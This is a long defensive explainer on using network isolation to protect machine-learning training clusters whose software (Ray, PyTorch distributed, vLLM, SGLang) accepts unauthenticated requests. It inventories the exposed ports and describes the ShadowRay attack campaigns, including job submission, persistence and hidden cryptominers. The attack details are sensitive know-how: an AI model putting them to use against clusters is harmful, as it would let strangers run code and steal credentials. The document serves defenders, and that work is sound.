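# Network isolation as a compensating control for machine-learning training clusters whose software lacks authentication

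## Why training software trusts its network, and what a compensating control is

Network isolation limits which machines can exchange traffic with a computer system. It matters more than usual for machine-learning training clusters, groups of machines that train a model together over a network, because much of the software that runs them lacks authentication, meaning it acts on requests without checking who or what sent them. Operators make up for the missing check by controlling which machines can reach the software. In security standards, a compensating control is a safeguard that stands in for a required one an organization cannot apply, and it is expected to give comparable protection.

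### How a distributed training job works

A hypothetical company has a training cluster of 16 machines, each with 8 GPUs. One of the 16 also serves as the head node, which coordinates the others and accepts new work. Two teams share the cluster, and neither needs the other's data. The surrounding company network has 2,000 hosts, including laptops, build servers and meeting-room screens.

Suppose one team trains a model on all 128 GPUs. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the training data. The team starts the same program 128 times, once per GPU, and the resulting processes have to find each other. In PyTorch, a widely used open-source training framework, a component called c10d handles this. According to Maitra's *PyTorch distributed is changing and TorchComms is why* (2026), "distributed" still means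 c10d for most PyTorch users.

The copies find each other through a meeting point. Each process starts with one address and one port, and the machine at that address sets up all the connections, according to PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017). PyTorch's *Rendezvous* (2021) describes a more flexible procedure, in which every machine contacts the meeting point and waits until a minimum number have arrived. After a grace period for late arrivals, 30 seconds by default, the membership list closes. All the machines then have the same list of members, and each process has a rank, here a number from 0 to 127. They also share a key-value store, a small database where processes post the details that others need to connect to them.

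With the default store, a machine can join a job without proving its identity. It needs the address of the rendezvous point and the job's run ID, a label that directs machines to the right job and is usually just the job number. Membership can also change during a run. A machine that arrives late waits, and the job can admit it at the next rendezvous.

Once training starts, every GPU computes gradients for each small batch of data, which indicate how each of the model's parameters should change. All copies of the model have to make the same change, so the GPUs average their gradients in a joint operation called all-reduce. A model with one billion parameters produces 4 GB of gradients at every step, because each parameter needs one four-byte number (Singh, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *The Big Send-off*). PyTorch splits the gradients into pieces of 48 to 80 MB and sends them while the GPUs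 are still computing.

In the common ring version of the all-reduce, each GPU passes pieces of the gradients to its neighbor. With R GPUs and M bytes of gradients, every GPU sends 2(R−1)M/R bytes, a formula given in *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026), a paper on modeling underground reservoirs. For 128 GPUs and 4 GB of gradients, each GPU sends about 7.9 GB at every step, and a long run has many thousands of steps. The reservoir model was smaller, with about 800 MB of gradients per exchange, and communication added almost no time because it overlapped with computation. Anything that slows individual messages reduces the benefit of that overlap.

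Many teams start such jobs through Ray, an open-source system that spreads Python programs over a cluster. The operator starts the head node first, then gives its address to the worker machines (Anyscale, *Distributed Ray Overview*). Users can then submit jobs to the cluster or connect to the head node and work interactively (Ray, *Key Concepts*). Ray runs the resulting tasks across the machines. It relies heavily on pickle, Python's format for turning objects into bytes, and loading a pickle can run code that the sender put inside it.

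### Why the makers left authentication out

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, states that "for performance reasons" the distributed components have no authorization protocol and send their messages unencrypted. The components accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checks. XGBoost, a library for training decision-tree models, has a similar policy. Its *Security disclosure* also cites performance as the reason for ruling out authentication and encryption by TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, for connections between workers.

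Securing the traffic between GPUs can slow training considerably. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured the slowdown when GPUs encrypt and verify every gradient message they exchange. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. The slowdown comes from the number of cryptographic operations. With n GPUs and k all-reduces per step, each GPU performs 4k(n−1) rounds of cryptographic work. GPT-2-XL needs 142 all-reduces per step, so each of the four GPUs performs 1,704 rounds. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced that model's slowdown to about threefold.

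Those numbers do not carry over directly to a cluster like the one above. Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption in software because NVIDIA had not released the drivers for it. They studied links inside a single server and assumed an attacker who already controls that server's operating system. Even at face value, the result is a reason not to encrypt gradients, but checking identity when a worker joins takes much less work. The 128 processes would each present a credential a few times at the start and then train for days. Performance therefore explains the unencrypted gradients much better than it explains a meeting point that admits anyone. A check at the start would still be worth less than full protection, because someone on the network path could tamper with the unprotected messages that follow.

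The software's origins probably explain the rest, though the evidence is indirect because its makers do not cite this history in their security pages. All-reduce and related operations come from scientific supercomputing, where programs have long called them through MPI, the Message Passing Interface. PyTorch can still use MPI instead of its own communication code if a user builds it that way. On a research supercomputer, people log in through a controlled entry point and a scheduler assigns them machines. Anyone who can send a packet on the internal network has already passed a check, and repeating it for each connection would gain the site little. Software designed on the assumption that everyone on the network has been checked works the same way on an office network, where that assumption is false.

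Anyscale, the company behind Ray, defends the software's lack of authentication on the grounds that Ray exists to run code that its users send. In *Update on Ray CVEs CVE-2023-6019, CVE-2023-6020, CVE-2023-6021, CVE-2023-48022, CVE-2023-48023* (2023), Anyscale responded to several reported flaws, including a bug that let a malformed web request run code through the Ray dashboard. Anyscale fixed the bug but pointed out that anyone able to send that request could also have legitimately asked the dashboard to run the same code, so the bug gave an attacker nothing extra. On this view, the security boundary lies outside the cluster, and the lack of authentication is not a vulnerability "or even a bug."

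This reasoning is sound, but it relies entirely on whoever sets the network boundary. Attackers have since found many clusters without one, in the campaigns that researchers named ShadowRay. Anyscale later addressed part of this problem. Until November 2025, open-source Ray enforced no authentication between users and the dashboard. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called this sufficient for trusted environments but not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted ones. Since version 2.52.0, operators can require a token, a shared secret that accompanies each request.

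Administrators usually wait for a fixed version of flawed software, but because of the makers' position, one may never come for these flaws. A cluster that is up to date and has a clean patch report can therefore still let strangers run code on it. Public databases give each known flaw a CVE number. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), covers running code through Ray's job interface. It is labeled "Disputed" and records the vendor's view that the report is irrelevant. In *CVE-2024-48063*, the maintainers of the Linux distribution Debian list a PyTorch flaw of the same kind as unfixed and unimportant, a "non issue," because PyTorch's documentation limits the feature to internal communication.

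PyTorch's maintainers warn that its distributed features "are not built for use in untrusted environments or networks." Ray's developers write on its *Security* page, "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." They add that the new token supplements a controlled network and does not replace it. vLLM, a program for serving language models, uses PyTorch's distributed features, and its developers repeat PyTorch's warning in their documentation and recommend network isolation among other measures.

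### What a compensating control has to match

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes baselines, which are lists of the safeguards that a system should have. Its glossary defines *compensating controls* as controls "employed in lieu of the controls in the baselines" that "provide equivalent or comparable protection for a system or organization." An older version of the definition, under *compensating security control*, uses the phrase "safeguard or countermeasure" and refers to low, moderate and high baselines, but it also requires comparable protection.

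NIST's baselines require an organization to identify and authenticate its users. A cluster whose software cannot do this does not meet the requirement. An operator who proposes a firewall instead has to show that it provides comparable protection, which requires knowing what authentication would have provided.

Authentication identifies who or what is making a request, such as an engineer or a scheduled job. The software can then decide what that caller may do, so that a team can stop its own jobs but cannot touch another team's. It can also record the caller's name, which investigators need when a model file goes missing. But permissions and records take further work. The security firm Bishop Fox pointed out in 2023, as SecurityWeek reported, that an administrator who turned on Ray's TLS authentication still could not give users different permissions, such as a read-only view of the dashboard.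 Ray's developers state on their security page that Ray has no access controls for developers who share a cluster.

A network rule works with much less information, namely a packet's source, destination and port. A request that reaches the head node from an engineer's workstation may have been sent by the engineer, by a colleague who logged in to the same workstation, or by malware that arrived by email. All three requests carry the same source address, so the rule treats them alike. If it admits the workstation, it gives all three senders access to everything the head node can do, because nothing past the firewall checks permissions. The firewall's log will show an address and a time, and someone will have to work out afterwards who was using the machine.

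How well isolation can substitute for authentication therefore depends on which hosts the network rule admits. If it admits 2,000 office machines, an address reveals almost nothing about who is connecting. An address is more informative when the rule admits only a gateway that requires each user to log in, because every connection from the gateway then comes from a user who has been authenticated. Ray's developers recommend this kind of arrangement when they tell operators to put strict network controls or an external authentication proxy in front of the dashboard and the job service. The head node still cannot identify the individual user unless the gateway passes on that user's identity and the software uses it.

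### The parts of a boundary

The boundary is the set of network rules that determine which machines can reach the cluster and which machines it can reach. Its parts have different names in different environments. If the company rents its 16 machines from a cloud provider, they sit in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network with its own addresses and routes. The company divides the VPC into subnets, ranges of addresses that can each have different routes, so one may have a route to the internet while another does not. A security group is a cloud firewall attached to the machines that lists the traffic they may receive and send.

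Many companies run their training software on Kubernetes, a system that places programs on a pool of machines. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that share a network address. A Ray node on Kubernetes is a pod, so two teams' Ray nodes can run on the same physical machine, and network rules that only distinguish between machines cannot isolate them from each other.

The gradients usually travel on a separate network, called the GPU fabric, which carries data between GPUs on different machines much faster than the ordinary network could. This fabric is often built with InfiniBand, which a firewall for ordinary internet traffic does not filter. An operator can therefore close every port on the ordinary network and still leave the GPU fabric unfiltered.

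If the example cluster is on the company network with no boundary and Ray's token is switched off, each of the 2,000 hosts can reach each of the 16 machines. That adds 32,000 pairs to the 120 the machines need to talk to each other. Training needs almost none of the 32,000, except those from the few workstations where people submit jobs. Ray's head node accepts work around the clock, and PyTorch's ports are open whenever a job is running. Any of the 2,000 hosts can therefore run code on the cluster, with the same access to training data and model files as the jobs themselves. An intruder who controls one infected laptop can do this without a password or a software bug.

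## Finding the services that run work for anyone who can reach them

Before the company can set a network boundary, it has to know which programs on its 16 machines accept connections and which of those would run code sent by anyone who can connect. It has to build this inventory from the machines themselves. Documentation gives only part of the answer, because many of the ports change from one run to the next and who can reach them depends on the local configuration.

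### Taking the inventory

A program accepts connections through a listening socket, which combines a network address with a port number. On Linux, the command `ss -ltnp`, run as root, lists every listening TCP socket and the process that owns it. The operator runs it on all 16 machines during a job, since PyTorch's ports exist only as long as the job does, and repeats this for each kind of job, because different kinds open different ports. On Kubernetes, each pod normally has its own list of sockets, so the command must also run inside the pods.

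The operator also notes the address on which each service listens. A service on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. A service on 0.0.0.0 (or `[::]`, the IPv6 equivalent) accepts them through all of the machine's network interfaces. In the example cluster, that makes it reachable from the company network and, if the GPU fabric carries IP traffic, from the fabric too. Loopback is much safer, but until version 2.52.0 fixed CVE-2025-62593, a malicious web page could still reach Ray through a developer's own browser.

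The operator then records whether a single message from a sender without credentials can run code, stop or change someone's work, or only read information. This can usually be found in the documentation, without attacking the cluster. The operator also records which account owns the process, because a stranger's code would run with that account's privileges.

Scanning the cluster from another machine also helps, but it shows only the ports that are open at that moment and that no firewall blocks. The Ray dashboard, for example, runs as a separate process that can crash unnoticed, according to Ray's configuration guide, and its port then stays closed until somebody restarts Ray. A scan before the restart would report the port as closed, even though the cluster would accept anyone's jobs again afterward.

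### Ray's ports

Three of Ray's services give complete access to the cluster, according to Ray's security page. The dashboard is a web page for monitoring the cluster. The Jobs API shares the dashboard's port, 8265, and runs whatever command it receives. Ray Client, on port 10001, lets a programmer work with the cluster interactively from another computer.

Ray's dashboard listens only on loopback by default, but many clusters override this. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes deployment templates on GitHub that open the dashboard on all interfaces. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, recommends searching cluster configurations, container images and Helm charts (packaged Kubernetes configurations) for the setting `--dashboard-host=0.0.0.0`. He also suggests checking places that people forget, such as long-lived notebook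 environments and build-server images.

The dashboard agent is easier to overlook. It runs on every machine, listens on port 52365 by default, and includes a job agent that starts submitted jobs. *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers have used an exposed job agent to install cryptocurrency miners. An operator who closes only port 8265 on the head node may leave port 52365 open on all 16 machines.

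The head node also runs a control store on port 6379, which tracks the cluster's machines. New workers contact it to join. Each worker process takes a port between 10002 and 19999. Every machine opens five more ports with random numbers, for purposes such as moving data and reporting measurements. With one worker per GPU, each machine has at least 14 listening ports, or 224 across the cluster. The head node adds three, for a total of at least 227 before PyTorch opens any. Of these, 80 have random numbers that nobody can look up in advance.

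Some requests do damage without running any code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that in Ray 2.53.0 and earlier, a single unauthenticated request could delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests to finished models. The operator should also note the Ray version and whether the cluster requires a token, as all clusters do by default from version 2.61.

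### Why loading a pickle can run code

Ray's internal ports are dangerous because its processes exchange Python objects using cloudpickle, an extension of the pickle format. A process that loads an object from a stranger may run the stranger's code.

A pickle works more like a short program than like stored data. Python carries out its instructions one at a time. Some put numbers or text into memory, and others look up a function by name and call it with values from the pickle. Python needs such calls to rebuild ordinary objects. To rebuild a date, for example, it calls the function that creates dates. But whoever writes the pickle chooses the function, and can choose one that runs operating-system commands. Python makes the call while loading the pickle, so inspecting the object afterwards is too late to prevent it.

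Cloudpickle can also include the body of a function. Ray needs this to send a researcher's new code to machines that do not already have it.

A program can refuse pickles that call unapproved functions. PyTorch's `weights_only=True` option does this for model files, and PyTorch's maintainers consider it secure as far as they know. They consider safetensors, a more restricted file format, safer still. The filter works because a model file should contain little besides numbers. Such a filter would not protect Ray, which has to accept functions in order to work.

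### PyTorch's ports, and why TCPStore listens everywhere

PyTorch's security policy lists three components that act on messages from anyone: RPC, c10d and TCPStore. RPC (remote procedure call) lets one process ask another to run a function, so a stranger's message can run code directly. The c10d component mostly moves numbers between processes, but it can also send Python objects, which it encodes with pickle. TCPStore is the default key-value store through which the processes find each other. A stranger who can reach it can read, overwrite or delete its entries, which is enough to stall a job. Some of the values that processes read from the store are also pickles, so writing to it can lead to running code too. The inventory should therefore record all three components as able to run a stranger's code.

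The store usually listens on port 29500, or on 29400 with the more flexible rendezvous procedure. By default it listens on all of the machine's network interfaces, as vLLM's developers warn, although operators often assume that it listens only on the address they configured. PyTorch uses that address only for outgoing connections, which the 128 processes make to reach the store. The process that hosts the store takes only the port number from the configuration and accepts connections on that port from any interface.

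Suppose the operator of the example cluster gives PyTorch the head node's address on the GPU fabric, to keep start-up traffic off the company network. All 128 processes connect over the fabric, but PyTorch's TCPStore still accepts connections on the company network, where 2,000 hosts can reach it. Nothing in the job's behavior reveals the mistake, which is visible only in the socket listing, where port 29500 is open on all interfaces. A programmer can avoid this by opening a socket on the right address and passing it to TCPStore, but a standard launch does not do so. The store can also be exposed when vLLM runs on a single machine, because vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed features there too.

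### NCCL and JAX

On NVIDIA hardware, PyTorch usually leaves the all-reduce to NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. NCCL needs its own start-up connection. One process opens a TCP port that the operating system picks, then creates an identifier containing the port's address and a random number. PyTorch passes the identifier to the other processes through TCPStore, and they use it to connect and exchange set-up details. The random number keeps stray connections out, but anyone who can read the store can read the number. NCCL moves raw numbers rather than Python objects, so an unwanted message is more likely to hang or crash the job than to run code.

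JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing and machine learning, uses a coordinator for the same purpose. Process 0 starts it on a port chosen by the user or scheduler, and the other processes connect to it. Like TCPStore, it listens on all the machine's addresses unless the user specifies a separate listening address. Anyone who can reach it may be able to interfere with the job's membership and shared settings, so it needs the same protection.

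### Model servers inside a training job

In reinforcement learning, the model in training generates answers, and the job scores them and adjusts the model accordingly. Teams often run a serving program such as vLLM or SGLang inside the training cluster to generate the answers quickly, which puts a web server next to the training processes.

vLLM can require an API key, a secret that accompanies each request, but the key protects only web addresses that begin with `/v1`. A request to `/invocations` gets answers from the same model without a key, and a request to `/pause` stops the server from generating text. A tester who tries a `/v1` address, gets a refusal and records the server as authenticated has drawn the wrong conclusion.

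Reinforcement learning also gives teams a reason to run vLLM in development mode, which its developers say never to enable in production. Between rounds of text generation, a job may put the server to sleep so that training can use the GPU memory, and the web server offers the sleep command only in this mode. The mode also opens an endpoint that runs arbitrary methods inside the server, which the developers call "extremely dangerous." An inventory of a reinforcement-learning job should therefore record the value of the environment variable `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE`.

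SGLang's server listens on port 30000 by default. It has endpoints that load new weights into a running model, because the training job has to update the model after each round. A stranger who reached one of these endpoints could replace the model that generates the training data.

The table shows the inventory for the example cluster, assuming that it runs each kind of job at some point and that Ray's token authentication is turned off.

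| Service | Default port | Where it runs | What one unauthenticated message can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray dashboard and Jobs API | 8265 | Head node | Run code on the cluster |
| Ray Client | 10001 | Head node | Run code on the cluster |
| Ray control store | 6379 | Head node | Change cluster records; treat as running code |
| Ray dashboard agent | 52365 | All 16 machines | Start a job |
| Ray workers | 10002–19999 | All 16 machines | Deliver a pickle; treat as running code |
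| Ray's other internal services | Random (five per machine) | All 16 machines | Varies; treat as running code |
| PyTorch TCPStore | 29500 or 29400 | One machine per job | Read or change the store; treat as running code |
| PyTorch RPC | Random | Every machine in the job | Run a function |
| NCCL start-up | Random | Every machine in the job | Hang or crash the job |
| JAX coordinator | Chosen per job | Machine with process 0 | Interfere with the job's membership |
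| vLLM web server | 8000 | Machines that generate text | Use or pause the model; in development mode, run internal methods |
| vLLM cache transfer | 14579 | Loopback, unless configured otherwise | Interfere with data passing between servers |
| SGLang web server | 30000 | Machines that generate text | Use the model or replace its weights |

### What attackers did with exposed clusters

Oligo Security has described two campaigns against Ray clusters that anyone on the internet could reach, the first in a March 2024 report. The usual starting date for the first campaign, September 2023, is inferred from a server address. The first miner Oligo found dated from February 21, 2024, but the address it used had accepted connections on the relevant port since September 5, 2023. This is consistent with a September start but doesn't prove it, because the server may have had another use before the campaign.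 *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo spotted in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024.

Both groups found their victims by getting them to call back. In the second campaign, the attackers sent many addresses a small job that only contacted a server they were watching. They logged these contacts with Interactsh, a free tool that security testers also use. Any cluster that appeared in the log had run the job and would run others. In the first campaign, the contact was only a DNS lookup, the request that translates a name into a network address.

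The attackers then submitted real jobs through the Jobs API. When a job failed, the second group read the error messages in Ray's job logs and corrected its code. It also looked for Amazon cloud credentials and skipped machines with fewer than four processors, later raising the minimum to eight. Lumelsky and Elbaz believe a language model wrote much of the attack code, judging from its comments and structure.

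Stolen credentials were probably the more serious loss in the first campaign, because attackers can keep using them after the operator closes the port. Oligo Security found exposed database passwords, private SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Training clusters tend to hold such credentials because their jobs fetch data and models from elsewhere. Many of the clusters also ran with root privileges.

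The second group used Ray's own scheduler to spread within a cluster. Its code retrieved a list of all working machines from Ray, then submitted a job to each one by name. In the example cluster, one request to the head node could run code on all 16 machines. A firewall around the cluster would not detect anything unusual in this step, because the instructions travel between machines that have to communicate anyway.

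The attackers also set up ways to return. They scheduled a task that fetched and ran a fresh copy of their code every 15 minutes, installed services named to resemble system components, and added their own SSH keys. They opened reverse shells, which are connections from the victim to the attacker that give the attacker a command line. One of these stayed open for 22 hours. Closing port 8265 would have removed none of this. The attackers used firewall rules to close ports and lock out rival groups, so if a port that was open last month is now closed and nobody in the company closed it, the operator should investigate the machine.

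Both groups then mined cryptocurrency. In the second campaign, the miners encrypted their traffic and sent it over port 443, as ordinary web browsing does. Some of the code used only about 60% of a cluster's processors to avoid notice, though Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw clusters at 99%. On one cluster of NVIDIA A100 GPUs, a miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use. The attackers in the 2026 case replaced the NVIDIA software library that reports GPU activity. An intruder who controls a machine can falsify its readings, so a normal-looking usage graph is weak evidence that the machine is clean.

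Oligo Security valued the machines and computing power that the first campaign might have compromised at almost $1 billion. Oligo cites cloud prices of up to $858,480 a year per machine, and at that price, renting about 1,165 machines for a year would cost $1 billion. The report doesn't estimate the attackers' income, though one of their accounts ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool.

Reporting the second group had little effect. GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code, removed the group's account on November 5, 2025, but by November 10 it was operating from GitHub. When its repository there was taken down on November 17, the group opened another the same day.

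### How many clusters are exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz write that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet in November 2025, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. This figure needs more caution than their account of the attacks. Elsewhere they give the number as "over 200,000" and describe the growth as tenfold, which would imply about 20,000 earlier servers, not a few thousand. The data comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, but do not estimate how many.

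Many of the apparent Ray servers could be fake. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Shodan listed more than 240,000 apparent servers for Confluence, a program for shared company documents, but only about 4,000 were genuine. At the same ratio, 230,000 apparent Ray servers would include fewer than 4,000 real ones. No evidence shows that the ratio applies to Ray, but the Confluence figures show how much such a count can overstate the real number.

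Honeypots also take few resources to run. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) presents one that imitates 14 AI services from a single container, nine of them on open ports, without running any model. It only has to look like a default installation, which is also how search engines identify the servers they count. It does not imitate Ray.

*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, gives a much lower independent count from the time of the first campaign. It reports 315 hosts with exposed Ray dashboards in March 2024, when Oligo was reporting thousands of compromised servers. Some of the Censys data is hard to explain. Afghanistan ranks second among the affected countries, ahead of the United States, which seems inconsistent with where GPU clusters are located. And 77% of the hosts had a login page, although Ray's dashboard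 offered no login at the time. Some operators may have put one in front of it, or Censys may have detected other software on the same host.

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the closest independent measurement for 2025. It used FOFA, a search engine similar to Shodan, and in April 2025 found 320,102 exposed services across 15 AI-related programs. These included 6,077 vLLM servers and 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which let users run Python from a web page. It counted only 365 instances of Ray Serve, but this does not contradict Oligo's number, because Ray Serve is a separate service on a different port and many Ray clusters never use it.

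The evidence supports a count of hundreds or thousands of clusters actually exposed in 2024, but it does not establish how much of the later growth was genuine. An operator does not need the total to decide whether to act. Hammouchi and Lenzini note that internet-wide scanners list newly exposed AI services within hours, so an unprotected cluster will not go unnoticed for long, however many others are exposed.

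### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

Both campaigns relied on CVE-2023-48022, the lack of authorization in Ray's Jobs API. It was one of five flaws that three groups of security researchers reported in late 2023. Anyscale fixed the other four in Ray 2.8.1 but disputed this one, saying the behavior was intended.

Anyscale disputed the vulnerability but, according to Oligo Security, acknowledged the missing authorization as technical debt, or work it had put off, and planned to add authorization in a later version. The company postponed the change because it was complex and could break existing clusters. The optional token followed in November 2025.

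Oligo objects that the "disputed" label can hide the flaw from companies that are exposed to it. Many companies learn about flaws from scanners that compare their software with public databases, and many scanners skip disputed entries. Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities database did not list the flaw when Oligo investigated the first campaign. Industry experts Oligo consulted did not know that the dashboard contained a Jobs API. Oligo calls the flaw a "shadow vulnerability," meaning one that attackers use while the victims' scanners fail to detect it.

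Anyscale's position that the behavior is intended is compatible with Oligo's position that operators need a warning about it. Hammouchi and Lenzini see exposure as the predictable result when software assumes a trusted network and leaves the operator to provide one. On that view, if operators never receive a warning, that is part of the problem, whatever the flaw is called.

The entry has become more visible since then. By November 2025, Google's database included it, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, listed the first campaign. NVD's own entry, last changed on December 17, 2025, still carries the "Disputed" label and now also mentions the token. Under the CVE program's rules, the label does not indicate which side is correct. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2023-48022* gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and an exploit prediction score of 0.918, meaning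 an estimated 92% chance that attackers will use it within 30 days.

Scanners would still be unreliable if the label were removed. The entry names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, but the Jobs API kept accepting unauthenticated jobs in later versions, so a scanner that matches version numbers exactly will pass a cluster running version 2.40, for example. NVD also files the flaw under server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests, so a search for missing authentication may not find it. The socket listing does not depend on the entry. If port 8265 is open on all interfaces and token authentication is off, anyone who can reach the port can run code on the cluster, whichever version of Ray is installed.

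## Closing the outer boundary in a cloud account

The example cluster has at least 227 open ports, and most of them lead to software that runs whatever it receives. Many of the port numbers are random, so an operator who closed them one at a time would have to start again with each job. It is easier to block all incoming connections and then allow the few that people need. Suppose the company rents its 16 machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and has linked its office network to the cloud, so that all 2,000 office hosts can reach the machines at their private addresses.

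### Building the boundary in order

The operator starts by creating a separate cloud account for the cluster, or at least a separate VPC. A separate account is safer because it also limits who can change the network. In a shared account, an administrator of the company website may have permission to edit the cluster's firewall rules. A separate VPC in the same account isolates the traffic but does not remove that permission.

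The operator then places all 16 machines in private subnets, which have no route to or from the internet, and gives them no public addresses. This prevents anyone on the internet from reaching them directly, even if a firewall rule is wrong. If jobs need to download something, a NAT gateway can let the machines connect to the internet without letting outsiders connect to them.

Private subnets offer no protection against other private networks, so the operator next reviews the links to them. Peering lets machines in two VPCs reach each other at private addresses. The operator removes every peering connection the cluster does not need and records why the others stay. On AWS, traffic cannot cross a peered network to reach a third. Google's Private Service Connect interface, which links managed training jobs to a customer's network, does allow this, according to Google Cloud's *Set up a Private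 Service Connect interface for Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. One approved link can therefore connect a job to other VPCs and offices that the operator did not consider.

The last step is to attach a new security group to all 16 machines. A new group on AWS admits no incoming traffic, so the operator adds a rule that names the group itself as the permitted source. AWS's *Configure security group rules* gives the command-line option for this, `--source-group`, which replaces the usual address range. A replacement machine gains access when the operator attaches the group to it, and unrelated machines in the same subnet have no access. A rule based on addresses would admit any machine that later received an address in the range.

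Any machine with the group attached can now submit work. Saglam likewise warns that every host inside Ray's network boundary is in effect authorized to submit jobs. The company should therefore give the cloud permissions for attaching the group and editing its rules only to people it would trust with the whole cluster.

### Why members need almost every port open to each other

The rule between members allows all traffic because the machines need a much wider range of ports among themselves than users do. The usual advice to open only the ports a program needs works well for people outside the cluster. Ray's *Best practices for deploying large clusters* explains that users need only the dashboard and Ray Client.

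Ray's default range for workers covers 9,998 ports, and Ray's developers advise keeping the range wide in case other programs occupy some of the ports. NCCL takes its ports from the range Linux reserves for temporary use, normally 32768 to 60999, which adds 28,232. A port list for these two programs alone would cover 38,230 ports, or about 58% of all TCP ports.

NVIDIA's *Networking Troubleshooting* shows how to restrict NCCL to ports 50000 to 51000 by changing a Linux setting. The setting applies to every program on the machine, so they would all share 1,001 temporary ports. The security gain would be small, because blocking ports that no program uses removes no risk, and the software using the open ports still does not authenticate connections. Limiting which hosts can connect protects the cluster much more than limiting the ports.

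A cluster that uses AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) cannot restrict traffic between its machines to a list of ports. EFA is a network adapter that speeds up this traffic by letting programs bypass much of the operating system's networking software. According to AWS's *Get started with EFA and MPI for HPC workloads on Amazon EC2*, it requires a security group that allows all traffic to and from the group itself. This is probably because EFA's own protocol does not use TCP or UDP ports, so a rule that lists ports cannot cover it.

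The rule must also name a security group. AWS's *File system access control with Amazon VPC* warns that a rule specifying an address range does not meet EFA's requirement, even if the range is 0.0.0.0/0, which covers every IPv4 address. An engineer who opens the cluster to every address to repair a stalled EFA job will therefore expose the cluster without fixing the job.

The same requirement can extend the boundary to storage. If the cluster uses EFA to reach Amazon's FSx for Lustre, a fast shared file system, the file system's security group and the cluster's must allow all traffic to each other. Any other machine in the file system's group could then reach every port on the cluster, so the operator should use that group only for the file system. The example cluster keeps its data in object storage, so it does not need this rule.

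### The four-zone layout

NIST's layout for supercomputers also suits a training cluster. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security*, divide a system into four zones:

- The access zone contains login machines and web portals. It is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks.
- The management zone contains the scheduler, the logs and the tools that configure the machines. Administrators reach it through a bastion host, which is a hardened gateway machine, or through a VPN with its own login.
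- The computing zone contains the machines that run jobs.
- The storage zone contains the file systems that hold users' data.

In the example, the gateway belongs in the access zone and the 15 worker machines in the computing zone. The head node is harder to place because it coordinates the cluster, which is a management task, but also has eight GPUs and runs training code. The company could move the coordinating work to a small machine without GPUs, but this would add less protection than on a conventional supercomputer because Ray's head node and workers have to exchange traffic freely. The second ShadowRay group used the head node to run code on every machine.

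It is safer to treat all 16 machines as one zone and assume that an intruder on any of them controls the rest. The management zone then holds what the jobs do not need to change, such as machine images, old logs and the permissions to edit the network. Investigators can still use the logs stored there even if an intruder takes over the whole cluster.

Storage needs its own strict rule about which hosts can connect. On most supercomputers, the machine that connects to a file system also enforces the permissions on its files. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine able to connect would have complete control of the data, so file permissions do not protect the data when the storage network admits too many hosts.

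AWS publishes templates that build the four zones as subnets and security groups within one VPC. The templates are written for Slurm, a scheduler common on supercomputers, so a team that uses Ray has to check that they also allow Ray's traffic between members.

Guo and colleagues describe their publication as a conceptual guide, not a list of requirements, so copying the layout does not prove that a compensating control is adequate. An assessor may find the companion document, SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, more useful. It adapts NIST's general controls to HPC systems and names AI training as one use of these systems. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* announced the final version on May 4, 2026.

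### How people reach the dashboard

Engineers still have to submit jobs and check on them. The company can give engineers access through an SSH tunnel, a VPN or a proxy that checks identity. Guo and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication for logins to such systems, and it strengthens all three methods.

SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote machines, can carry other connections inside its own encrypted one. An engineer runs this command on a laptop:

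`ssh -J gateway -L 8265:localhost:8265 head-node`

The engineer then uses a browser to connect to port 8265 on the laptop. SSH carries the traffic through the gateway to the head node, where it reaches the dashboard on the loopback address. The dashboard can keep its default setting, and the head node only has to accept connections from the gateway on port 22.

With this command, SSH checks the engineer's credentials at both machines, and if each engineer has a personal account, the logs record who connected. SSH does not check what uses the tunnel afterwards, so any program on the laptop can send requests through it. On Ray versions before 2.52.0, CVE-2025-62593 also lets a malicious web page send requests to port 8265 on the laptop, and a running tunnel forwards them to the cluster. Saglam explains that the attack works in Firefox and Safari but not in Chrome.

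The tunnel should start on the laptop, not the gateway. Guo and colleagues note that on shared login machines, users may be able to use ports that others have opened. A tunnel that starts on the gateway could therefore let everyone logged in there submit jobs.

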